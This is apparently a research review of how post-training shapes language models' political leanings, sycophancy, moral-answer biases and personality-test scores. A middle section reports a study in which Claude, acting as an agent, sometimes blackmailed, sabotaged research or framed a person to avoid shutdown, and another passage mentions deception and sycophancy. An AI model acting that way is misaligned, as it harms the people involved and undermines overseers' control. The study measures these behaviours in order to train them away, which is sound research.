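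| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

Because agreement can only range from 0 to 1, the highest possible average is 0.25. SFT followed by DPO reached about two thirds of that. Paths that ended in GRPO amplified least, though GRPO's effect depended heavily on the model. After SFT and GRPO, amplification was 0.01 to 0.03 for Qwen and 0.11 to 0.14 for OLMo. Amplification also appeared when the researchers changed the random seed or the wording of the test prompt, mixed in general training data, or started from models that were already instruction-tuned.

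The order of DPO and GRPO matters, probably because a model learns nothing from GRPO when all eight of its sampled answers choose the same option and earn nearly the same reward. DPO tends to make a model confident in one option, so its answers vary little in a later GRPO stage. DPO can follow GRPO without this problem because DPO uses answer pairs that are already in the data.

Some of the amplification comes from the scoring. For example, a model could learn a 70% Democratic mixture perfectly and give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7 on every question. The agreement score counts only the most probable answer, which would always be the Democratic one, so agreement would be 1 and amplification 0.3. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a score that compares the model's full probabilities with each group's distribution of answers. With this score, amplification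 was smaller, especially for SFT, but still present.

This second score doesn't fully solve the problem, because on many questions the two groups answer almost alike. Suppose that 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes. A model that says yes with a probability of 0.7 is more extreme than either group. The formula counts this as complete agreement with the Democrats, even though the model matches its training mixture exactly. There is separate evidence that DPO training itself makes the model more confident in its answers. After training on a balanced mixture, confidence was below 0.25 for SFT and about 0.7 for SFT followed by DPO, on a scale from 0 (every option is equally likely) to 1 (the model is certain). Either way, a user who sees only the most likely answer gets the majority's opinion.

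Having the models reason before answering largely removed the amplification. After the researchers trained them on short chains of reasoning that led to each group's answer, the models' agreement with each group stayed close to that group's share of the training data. Agreement still rose with that share, so reasoning reduced the exaggeration but did not remove the preference. Reasoning may reduce the exaggeration because it commits the model to a side before it answers, and that side can differ from question to question. Consistent with this, the models were almost certain of their answers after reasoning, whatever the mixture of training data.

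### From trained questions to new ones

The negative scores in the last column of the table mean that the imbalance was smaller on new questions than in the training data, but still present. Agreement on new questions rose as the mixture increased from roughly 30% to 70%, then levelled off. For Llama, the average distance from 0.5 fell from 0.36 on trained questions to 0.19 on new ones for party, and from 0.37 to 0.09 for education. Perhaps party preferences carried over better because a person's party predicts their answers across many issues more reliably than their education does.

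The models had therefore learned something more general than a list of answers. But making a model's survey answers more Republican or more Democratic does not reliably change how it treats people from different social groups. Results on three tests of social bias, including one about stereotypes and one about decisions on individuals, did not consistently follow the changes in opinion.

### Removing a preference later

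Further training on balanced data can correct a model's one-sided preference when the method is SFT, but often fails with the other methods. Liu and colleagues took eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 and trained each one further on every mixture. A second round of SFT brought all eleven back to 0.5 when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic.

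DPO kept more of the earlier preference. A model first trained only on Republican answers still agreed more with Republicans after DPO with 60% Democratic preferred answers. It became roughly neutral at 70% and leaned Democratic at 80%. DPO on balanced preference data would therefore change such a model's political leaning only slightly.

With GRPO, the same model still leaned Republican even when training rewarded only Democratic answers, probably because a model that never gives the Democratic answer scores zero on all eight attempts and so doesn't change. Combining DPO and GRPO made bias even harder to remove in most cases. After SFT, DPO and GRPO, no final mixture restored balance for 4 of the 11 starting versions of Llama, 5 of Qwen and 8 of OLMo. This sequence also amplified bias the least, so low amplification doesn't mean a model will be easy to correct.

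A reversed preference can also be easy to undo, and how easy can differ greatly between models that give the same survey answers. The researchers took models trained first on Republican answers and then on Democratic ones, and halved the change that the last stage had made to the weights. Of the answers that had matched the Democrats, 94% switched to the Republican answer when the last stage was DPO, compared with 38% when it was a second round of SFT. When both stages had favoured the Republicans, halving the last change switched almost no answers.

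### Passing a preference to another model

Developers often use distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues tested whether a preference passes from teacher to student when the training data contain no opinions. In pairs of Llama teachers with opposite preferences, each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, a test of general knowledge or a set of school mathematics problems. They then trained students from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families to reproduce those answers.

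In every combination, the student whose teacher favoured the first group agreed with that group more than the other student did. This also held on opinion questions the teachers had not been trained on. The mathematics problems required written solutions, so the effect can't come only from a habit of choosing certain option numbers. However, the teachers were built to be one-sided, and an ordinary assistant with a milder preference might pass on much less.

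This makes it hard to clean a dataset by reading it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has similarly reported that removing supervised fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often does surprisingly little to reduce that trait in Gemini. The traits include negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. The team considers seven possible explanations.

### Partisan structure beneath neutral answers

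A model may give a balanced answer because it no longer represents the difference between two political sides, or because it still represents the difference but doesn't express a preference. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for this difference inside Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the base model with Instruct, the version Meta trained with SFT and DPO. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The Instruct version described Medicare for All neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion debate.

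To measure partisanship inside the model, Tam used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. At each of its 32 layers, this model represents a text as a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe learned from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to tell Republican from Democratic authors, using only the numbers at layer 18 of the Instruct version. Given one tweet from each party, it would give the Republican's the higher score about 93.5% of the time. The probe's weights define a direction in the model's activity, and the partisan score of any text is its activity h multiplied by the weights w, number by number, and summed:

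partisan score = h · w

Across 84 sentence openings, scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the Instruct version. Almost all of the Instruct scores were on the Republican side of zero, with an average of 0.17. This doesn't mean the model leans right, because about two thirds of that average is a constant that reflects the congressional tweets used in the analysis. Most of the contribution from individual features came from one that responds to formal text with numbered points, a style more common among the Republican tweets. The Instruct scores may span a narrower range partly because that version begins many of its replies in much the same way.

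Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a second model that breaks the language model's activity into a small number of recognisable features. Tam read the tweets that activated each feature most and identified five features about political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. None of the five was active in the Instruct version on any of the 84 openings, but they were hardly active in the base model either. There, the anti-Biden feature was active on one opening, about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A social justice feature was active on six, three of which were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

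In a steering experiment, Tam added the direction of one feature to the layer 18 activations of the base and Instruct models as they wrote. With an anti-Biden feature, the base model called the government's diversity programmes "a joke", and with a feature for progressive advocacy it called them "a moral imperative". The Instruct model described the programmes neutrally in both cases. Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure in place but stopped it from affecting what the model writes.

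The evidence supports only a narrower version of the first half of that conclusion. The probe shows that the Instruct version can still distinguish Democratic from Republican language. Any model needs this ability to discuss politics, and it is different from holding a political opinion. The probe can't show that the structure is the same as in the base model, because Tam didn't train a probe on the base model. Adding a feature's direction also shifts the partisan score by the same amount in both models, but the arithmetic guarantees this for any model.

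The claim that the connection was cut also seems too strong. Tam cites earlier experiments on the Instruct version in which pushing along the whole partisan direction did change the model's political stance, though sometimes in the opposite way to what was expected. Alignment training seems to have made the text less sensitive to some partisan features, but still sensitive to the direction as a whole. Results from one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 show that neutral answers can coexist with a detailed internal representation of partisanship, but not how common this is or whether it holds for models with a different kind of alignment training.

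The format of the question also affects the opinions a model expresses. The Instruct version could give balanced responses because the openings let it list several views. The survey questions that Liu and colleagues used require the model to pick an option, and Tam suggests that forcing this choice partly explains the left-leaning answers in many earlier studies.

### How far alignment training generalises

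The effects of alignment training may not carry over to situations unlike those it covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined this by having Claude act as an agent in a fictional organisation, where it could reach its goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

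Researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of other situations.

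Training worked better on conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the model also did better on the separate audit. The quality of the advice mattered. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

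Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This suggests that alignment training can affect behaviour in situations that look very different from its examples. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. These tests measured behaviour, so they don't show whether the training also changed the models' political opinions or their judgement of other people's quarrels.

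Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from another team at Anthropic, was less hopeful. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found narrow effects as well as broad ones. In one of their tests, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its training was tied to the name. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. The successful datasets came from many rounds of trial and error, so they are better evidence of what careful training can achieve than of what alignment training usually does.

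In another encouraging result, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents worked on one failure at a time, and a method that reduces deception on a new test of deception has generalised less than one that trains a model to give advice and also makes it refuse to blackmail.

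## Do aligned models respond less like people than their base models do?

Post-training rewards helpful or correct answers, and people's answers are often neither. An aligned model might therefore predict people's behaviour less well than its base model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, a collection of hundreds of psychology experiments in text form. It covers 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses.

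Each record is a transcript of one participant's whole session. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string of letters was an English word and another key if it wasn't. One participant accepted "bloodshed" and rejected "westscheme", but also rejected "seaplane". A model that based its predictions only on which words exist would predict this participant's responses badly, because a human-like model also has to assign some probability to mistakes.

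### Scoring a prediction

Binz and colleagues score each prediction by its negative log-likelihood:

score = −ln(probability the model gave to what the person did)

Lower scores are better. A model that gave the person's actual response a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, and one that gave it 0.5 scores 0.69. Suppose 70% of people choose option A in an experiment and 30% choose option B. The table compares three models, each of which makes the same prediction for every person.

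| Probability the model gives to A | Score when the person chose A | Score when the person chose B | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.93 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

The model that matches the true proportions scores best. The second model favours the answer most people chose, but with so much confidence that it scores worse than the third, which favours the wrong answer. A worse score after post-training could therefore reflect only overconfidence, and Liu and colleagues did find that DPO raised confidence. To check this, Binz and colleagues also measured how often each model's most probable answer matched the participant's. Overconfidence alone would not change that figure, but the post-trained models did worse on it too.

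### A small but consistent loss

The main comparison by Binz and colleagues covers the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. They report the gap in human-likeness between a base model and its post-trained version as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, human-likeness fell by 0.11 with instruction tuning, 0.14 with training to reason and 0.07 with training to process images.

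All three effects are below a d of 0.2, which psychologists usually call small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen score from the base model is better than a randomly chosen score from the tuned one about 53% of the time. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison, and this consistency is more impressive than the size of the effects. The researchers got these results without the special markers that normally surround each message to a chat model. Adding the markers made the tuned models' predictions even worse, so the ordinary way of prompting an assistant widens the gap.

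The loss appeared in every type of experiment and was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up the rules of thumb people reason with, and that reasoning training replaces these with correct solutions. Most of the experiments concern learning, risk, memory or language. Only a few, such as economic games and moral dilemmas, involve social judgement, so the averages are weak evidence about any particular social task.

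The gap between Qwen's instruction-tuned models and their base models has grown with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, which could widen the gap even if the assistants did not get worse. These figures therefore don't show that the newest assistants are less human-like than the old ones.

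Researchers often try to make a model more human-like by giving it a persona. Binz and colleagues did this by putting a short interview before each transcript, with the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results. Adding the interview made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. This is possibly because the transcript already contains the participant's earlier responses, which may reveal more about the next one than age does. Personas may still help a model reproduce a group's average answers, which is a different task from predicting one person's responses.

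Post-training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Centaur is a language model that researchers fine-tuned on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks outside its training data, it predicted people's behavior better than it did before fine-tuning (average d = 0.28, SE = 0.10). So the loss of human-likeness seems to come from what developers usually train for, rather than from further training itself.

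### Doing nothing and saying "no"

When an assistant's answer to a logic puzzle differs from people's, the assistant may be right. Moral dilemmas rarely have agreed answers, but a respondent can still answer them inconsistently. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with people on dilemmas such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 favoured inaction (omission bias) more strongly than the 285 human participants did. In a second study, with 474 people, most models were also biased towards answering "no", while people were not.

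An example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* helps to separate the two leanings. In it, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model that says "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call and when asked whether you should stay on it has contradicted itself. To detect omission bias, we also need a version in which you are already with your roommate and the call is about to start. The table shows how three simple respondents would answer.

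| Where you are | Question | Always helps | Always does nothing | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| With your roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | No | No | No |
| With your roommate | Do you stay with your roommate? | Yes | Yes | No |

404 Media reports that, on questions about helping others, the models tested chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required a change of course, much as people did, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before. Rewording a question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Cheung and colleagues found both the preference for inaction and the sensitivity to wording again in a third study,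 which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar lean towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the evidence on where these biases come from, which is a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the pre-trained version and Centaur did not. Centaur had also been fine-tuned, so the difference points to chat training in particular. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases "likely arise" from this training, which seems suitably cautious for a result from one model family. The comparison doesn't identify which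 stage of Meta's post-training was responsible. A base model may also look unbiased partly because it barely responds to the question.

### Are newer models still biased this way?

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured omission bias in eight models, from Llama 3.1 to Qwen3.5. In one of their 218 scenarios, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. In one version, the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the other, it is whether to stop a friend who is about to do it. Answering "no" to both means leaving the deer to whatever would have happened anyway.

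The share of scenarios in which a model answered "no" to both questions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. In each of three model families, the larger model had the lower rate. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% at 8 billion parameters and 11% at 70 billion. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also answered "yes" to both questions in 23% of scenarios, so its low rate partly reflects a tendency to say "yes". The rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated moral philosophers disagreed. The average rate was 30% for the scenarios they kept and about 17% for a random sample of the 657 usable scenarios they chose from.

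A more basic problem with this design is that "no" means doing nothing in both versions. A respondent who always does nothing and one who always says "no" therefore give identical answers, as in the first and third rows of the roommate table. Some of what Lee and colleagues count as omission bias may be a preference for the word "no".

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) went further in separating such effects, giving 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families across 1.35 million trials. The questions asked whether the model approved of a course of action or whether it opposed it, and listed either "yes" or "no" first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning gave extreme results. When "yes" came first, it endorsed the same course of action 91 percentage points less often if endorsing it required answering "yes" rather than "no".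 When "no" came first, the difference was 49 points. The average of the two, 70 points, is the model's bias toward the word "no", and the order of the options shifts the difference by 21 points in either direction. Some of this model's answers were unreadable, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction.

GPT-5.6 Luna showed a difference of only 8 points on this test, but Huang found a different leaning after replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. Without reasoning, Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, approving when asked if it approved and opposing when asked if it opposed. This effect was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and more reasoning reduced it to 0.22. Reasoning also removed most of Sonnet 4.5's lean, but it didn't help every model.

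So the lean towards "no" in models from 2024 is not a fixed property of chat models, and much of it seems to depend on forcing a judgement into one word. When models stated their decisions in their own words, two other models classified the statements and agreed on 99.3% of them. The decisions also fitted well with the models' ratings of each course on a numerical scale. Huang tested only finished models, so these results don't show which training stage produced the leanings.

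### Following a misleading hint

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* compares training stages more directly, using five model families from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue could be a remark such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer", a set of worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply from the assistant. Following the cue resembles siding with users about their personal conduct, except that these questions have right answers.

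The table counts the cases in which a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong answer that the cue suggested.

| Model family | Switches, base version | Switches, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four families, the base version almost never followed the cue. Counts of switches exaggerate the contrast if a base model knows fewer answers, since it then has fewer chances to switch. The paper also gives rates for OLMo 2, whose base version switched on 5.3% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 57.7% after SFT. The later DPO and reinforcement learning stages barely changed how well the bias could be read from the model's internal activity. In this model at least, most of the bias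 seems to come from learning to imitate example answers during SFT, before any training on preferences.

Qwen2.5 is an exception, because its base version followed cues more often than its chat version did. Its developers had used earlier Qwen chat models to filter its pre-training data and write some of it. The base model may therefore have learned some of a chat model's behaviour before post-training began, though nobody has tested this explanation.

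A base model could also register the cue without acting on it. To look for this, the researchers used probes similar to Tam's to predict, from a base model's internal activity, on which prompts the chat version had switched its answer. The chat version might simply switch on harder questions, so they also ran the same probe on the prompts without the cue and compared the results.

The researchers measured how often the probe ranked a prompt where the model changed its answer above one where it kept it. Chance would give 50%. Outside Qwen, the cue improved this figure by only 1 to 9 percentage points in base models. In chat models, the probes beat chance by 20 to 31 points. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers corrected only the base models' figures for question difficulty. Still, the results make it less likely that base models contain the same biases without showing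 them in their answers. The clearest exception is a user's explicit suggestion, which improved the base models' figure by 17 points, compared with an average of 3 for five other cues.

Probes can pick up information that a model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether the probe's direction affects the chat models' answers by removing it from their activity. This restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of the switched cases, compared with fewer than 5% when they removed a random direction. The direction does influence the answer, but most of the errors remained after it was removed.

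These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the prompts were conversations, a format that most base models have rarely seen. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a separate study that used plain text, most base models did follow such hints. Second, the study that used conversations had no human participants. People are suggestible too, so a model that follows hints more often could be either more or less like them.

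### When two probabilities don't add up

Post-training can also push the same bias in opposite directions in different families. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave models 60 scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure, in percent. They define

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. If a model puts success at 70% and failure at 50%, the skew is 70 − 50 = 20. The paper's opening example, with success at 70% and failure at 15%, gives 70 − 85 = −15. That counts as pessimistic, though few people would call such a forecast gloomy.

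The formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two probabilities leaves the score unchanged. A consistent optimist who puts success at 90% and failure at 10% scores zero. Despite the name, skew measures how readily a model gives a high probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise this, noting that GPT-5.4 mini's positive score comes from overstating the probabilities of both success and failure.

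Cho and Koshiyama compared base and chat versions of eleven models. Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. It also raised Gemma 2 2B's skew by 53.5 points, from −17.5 to 36.0, and lowered Mistral Small's by 2.8. The chat version's skew was closer to zero in only five of the eleven pairs, so post-training did not generally make the models more consistent.

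Some of these comparisons are weak. The base version of Mistral Small gave a readable answer only about 11% of the time, and the two largest Llama base models did so about 60% of the time. There was also no human baseline. Among 16 finished models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fourteen had positive skew, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative skew. When a scenario stated the probability outright, the models repeated it and the skew disappeared.

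### Weighing pre-training against post-training

Itzhak and colleagues swapped fine-tuning data between base models and found that the base model affected the resulting biases more than the fine-tuning data did. Their finding and the results above seem to conflict but can both be right, because they compared the pattern of biases across tuned models, while the studies in this section compare a model's responses before and after tuning. The table illustrates this with invented scores for two biases.

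| Model | First bias | Second bias |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| A, tuned on dataset X | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A, tuned on dataset Y | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Base model B | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B, tuned on dataset X | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B, tuned on dataset Y | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Tuning makes every bias at least twenty times as large, so someone who compares a model before and after tuning would attribute the biases to tuning. But the two tuned versions of A are more like each other than like either version of B, so someone who swaps the datasets would attribute the biases to the base model. In this example, pre-training determines which bias is stronger, and post-training determines how much of it a user sees.

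Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the direction of the skew. Post-training probably causes the change within each pair, because the base model is the same. But Llama and Qwen differ in both their base models and their post-training, so either could explain why one family rises and the other falls. Testing this would require applying the same post-training to both base models, including the preference training that Itzhak and colleagues left out. It would also require several runs for each base model, since Itzhak and colleagues found that the random seed alone could reverse the sign of a bias.

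Whether pre-training or post-training has more influence probably depends on the bias. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotyped word associations form early in pre-training and barely change afterwards. Following a user's hint, preferring inaction and leaning towards "no" are more like habits of answering questions, which a base model has less reason to develop, so post-training probably affects them more than it affects stereotyped associations. This distinction is likely to become less clear as developers include more text from chat models in pre-training, as may have happened with Qwen2.5.

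## What do personality questionnaires reveal about the models that answer them?

Answering habits, such as the lean towards "no", matter even more in personality questionnaires, where respondents only pick points on a scale. A model might score high on agreeableness because it behaves agreeably, because it chooses whatever looks good, or because it favours the upper end of any scale. A single score can't separate these explanations, so researchers vary the questionnaire in ways that shouldn't affect a real trait and check which scores change.

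### Scores improve when the test is recognisable

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how many items from a 100-item Big Five questionnaire they put in each prompt. They started a new conversation for every batch, so a model that received one item at a time never saw the others. When GPT-4 received 20 items at once, its scores on all five traits moved towards the end that people prefer. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and the last column gives each change in human standard deviations, which measure how much people ordinarily differ.

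| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Scores shift by an average of 1.20 standard deviations from those the same model gets when it is given one item at a time. This shift is a social desirability bias, a lean towards answers that make the person described look good by common standards. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a shift that large would move an average person past about 88% of the population.

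The likely trigger is that the model recognises a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source of five randomly chosen items more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 could do so 45% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey had about the same effect as giving it five items together, even when the prompt contained only one item. This helps rule out another explanation, that a model answering many items at once keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

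Recognition doesn't fully predict the size of the shift. When the number of items rose from one to ten, GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 standard deviations and Llama 3 by 0.98, but Claude 3 Opus shifted by 0.62 and Claude 3 Haiku by 0.29, which was less than GPT-3.5's 0.48. Within each family, newer and larger models shifted more. Llama 2, for example, shifted by 0.18, far less than Llama 3. Developers have since replaced all of these models. The comparison also can't show which training stage was responsible, because successive models differ in both pre-training and alignment training.

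The bias changed little when Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the items in case the models had memorised them, put them in different orders, or varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. However, GPT-4's average shift fell from 1.15 standard deviations when agreement with every item indicated more of the trait to 0.54 when every item was reverse-keyed. A model that merely agreed more often as the batch grew would have looked less conscientious on the reversed items, so a habit of agreeing may explain part of the shift but not all of it.

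Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, published in November 2026, describes research by Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff on seven models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5. The researchers questioned each model ten times in German and compared the answers with those of 70 people. The models described themselves fairly consistently, and as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did.

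The models and the participants also wrote about their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress. Ten human raters read these texts and gave the models higher scores on every trait examined, especially emotional stability. This is useful evidence because models can't favour the upper end of a rating scale when they write open-ended answers. The raters may have been reacting to polished prose, though, and they could tell human from machine writing 83% of the time.

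It's also unclear whether a difference between a model's answers and people's answers is a bias. A chatbot that never loses its temper may be right to describe itself as calm. The experiment by Salecha and colleagues avoids this problem. GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose by more than a standard deviation when 19 other questions were in the prompt, and those questions can't have made the model itself that much more conscientious.

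### Choosing between equally attractive answers

Psychologists have the same trouble with people who have a reason to impress, and one remedy is the forced-choice test. Respondents choose between two statements that look equally good or equally bad, so they can't endorse everything flattering. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built a test of this kind for language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*.

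GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of the statements 30 times each on a scale from 1 to 9. Both models' ratings of a separate list of 100 adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, which makes the models a reasonable substitute for human judges. An optimisation program then picked 30 pairs of statements that concerned different traits but were almost equally desirable. The average gap in desirability within a pair was 0.03 points, and the largest was 0.18.

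One item pairs "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", which both scored 9.00. Another pairs "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) with "Dislike myself" (1.02). The model indicates which statement is more accurate on a seven-point scale, from the left one being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate.

A little algebra shows why matching should help. Let L be how well the left statement fits the respondent and R how well the right one does, and suppose that wanting to look good adds the same amount s to the appeal of each. The choice then depends on

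(R + s) − (L + s) = R − L

and s has disappeared. When a respondent rates each statement alone, s stays in both answers.

Okada and colleagues scored the test with a statistical model that estimates trait levels from the strength of each preference, which allows comparisons between respondents. If every choice simply gave a point to one trait or the other, everybody would have the same total, and nobody could score high on all five traits.

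They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025. Each model played 50 invented personas whose levels on the five traits the researchers had set in advance. Each persona completed the matched pairs and also rated the same 60 statements one by one. It did both twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a really good impression. The size of the bias for each trait is

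effect = average change in score ÷ standard deviation of the changes

where positive values mean a change in the desirable direction. If the personas' conscientiousness rose by 0.8 on average and the changes had a standard deviation of 0.4, the effect would be 2.

With ordinary ratings, the instruction to impress clearly shifted every trait in every model, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant at the 1% level. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 were significant, and the typical effect for a model dropped from above 0.5 to below 0.5. Some models still showed a noticeable bias.

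Part of that drop could come from noise. Calculating the effect involves dividing by the spread of the changes, so a less precise test gives a smaller effect even if the average change is the same. The forced-choice test is probably less precise, because it collects 30 answers and the ordinary one collects 60. But for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average profiles under the two instructions were also much closer together on the forced-choice test, which noise alone wouldn't cause.

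The matched pairs were somewhat worse than ordinary ratings at recovering the traits the researchers had assigned. Most correlations between assigned and estimated traits stayed above 0.5, but ordinary ratings often did better when the personas answered honestly. Matched pairs remove flattery by removing information, so they are only worth using when flattery is a real risk.

Okada and colleagues showed that matched pairs make it hard for a model to look good when told to. This is a severe test, but they didn't measure the bias that Salecha and colleagues found, which appeared without any such instruction. Matched pairs would probably reduce that bias too, since the same cancellation applies.

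### When the scale matters more than the question

Forced choice addresses the tendency to pick answers that look good, but it was not designed for a model that favours one end of a scale whatever the statement means. This second tendency appears to be the larger problem when researchers compare models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. About half the items for each trait were reverse-keyed.

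On the neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse one. The 20,993 people who agreed more with forward items tended to agree less with reverse ones, and their average answers to the two kinds of item correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait. Among the 56 models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. Models that gave higher agreement ratings to statements like "I worry about things" also tended to give higher ratings to statements like "I keep my cool".

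Meyer and colleagues separate the two influences with a simple model of how a respondent answers. Let m be the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's trait level and b their response bias, which is positive for a lean towards the high end. On forward items, the average answer is

F = θ + b

On reverse items, someone whose neuroticism is 4 should answer 2 if the midpoint is 3. The bias pushes upwards as before, so the average answer, before any reversal of the scoring, is

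R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes b, and adding them removes θ. This gives

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

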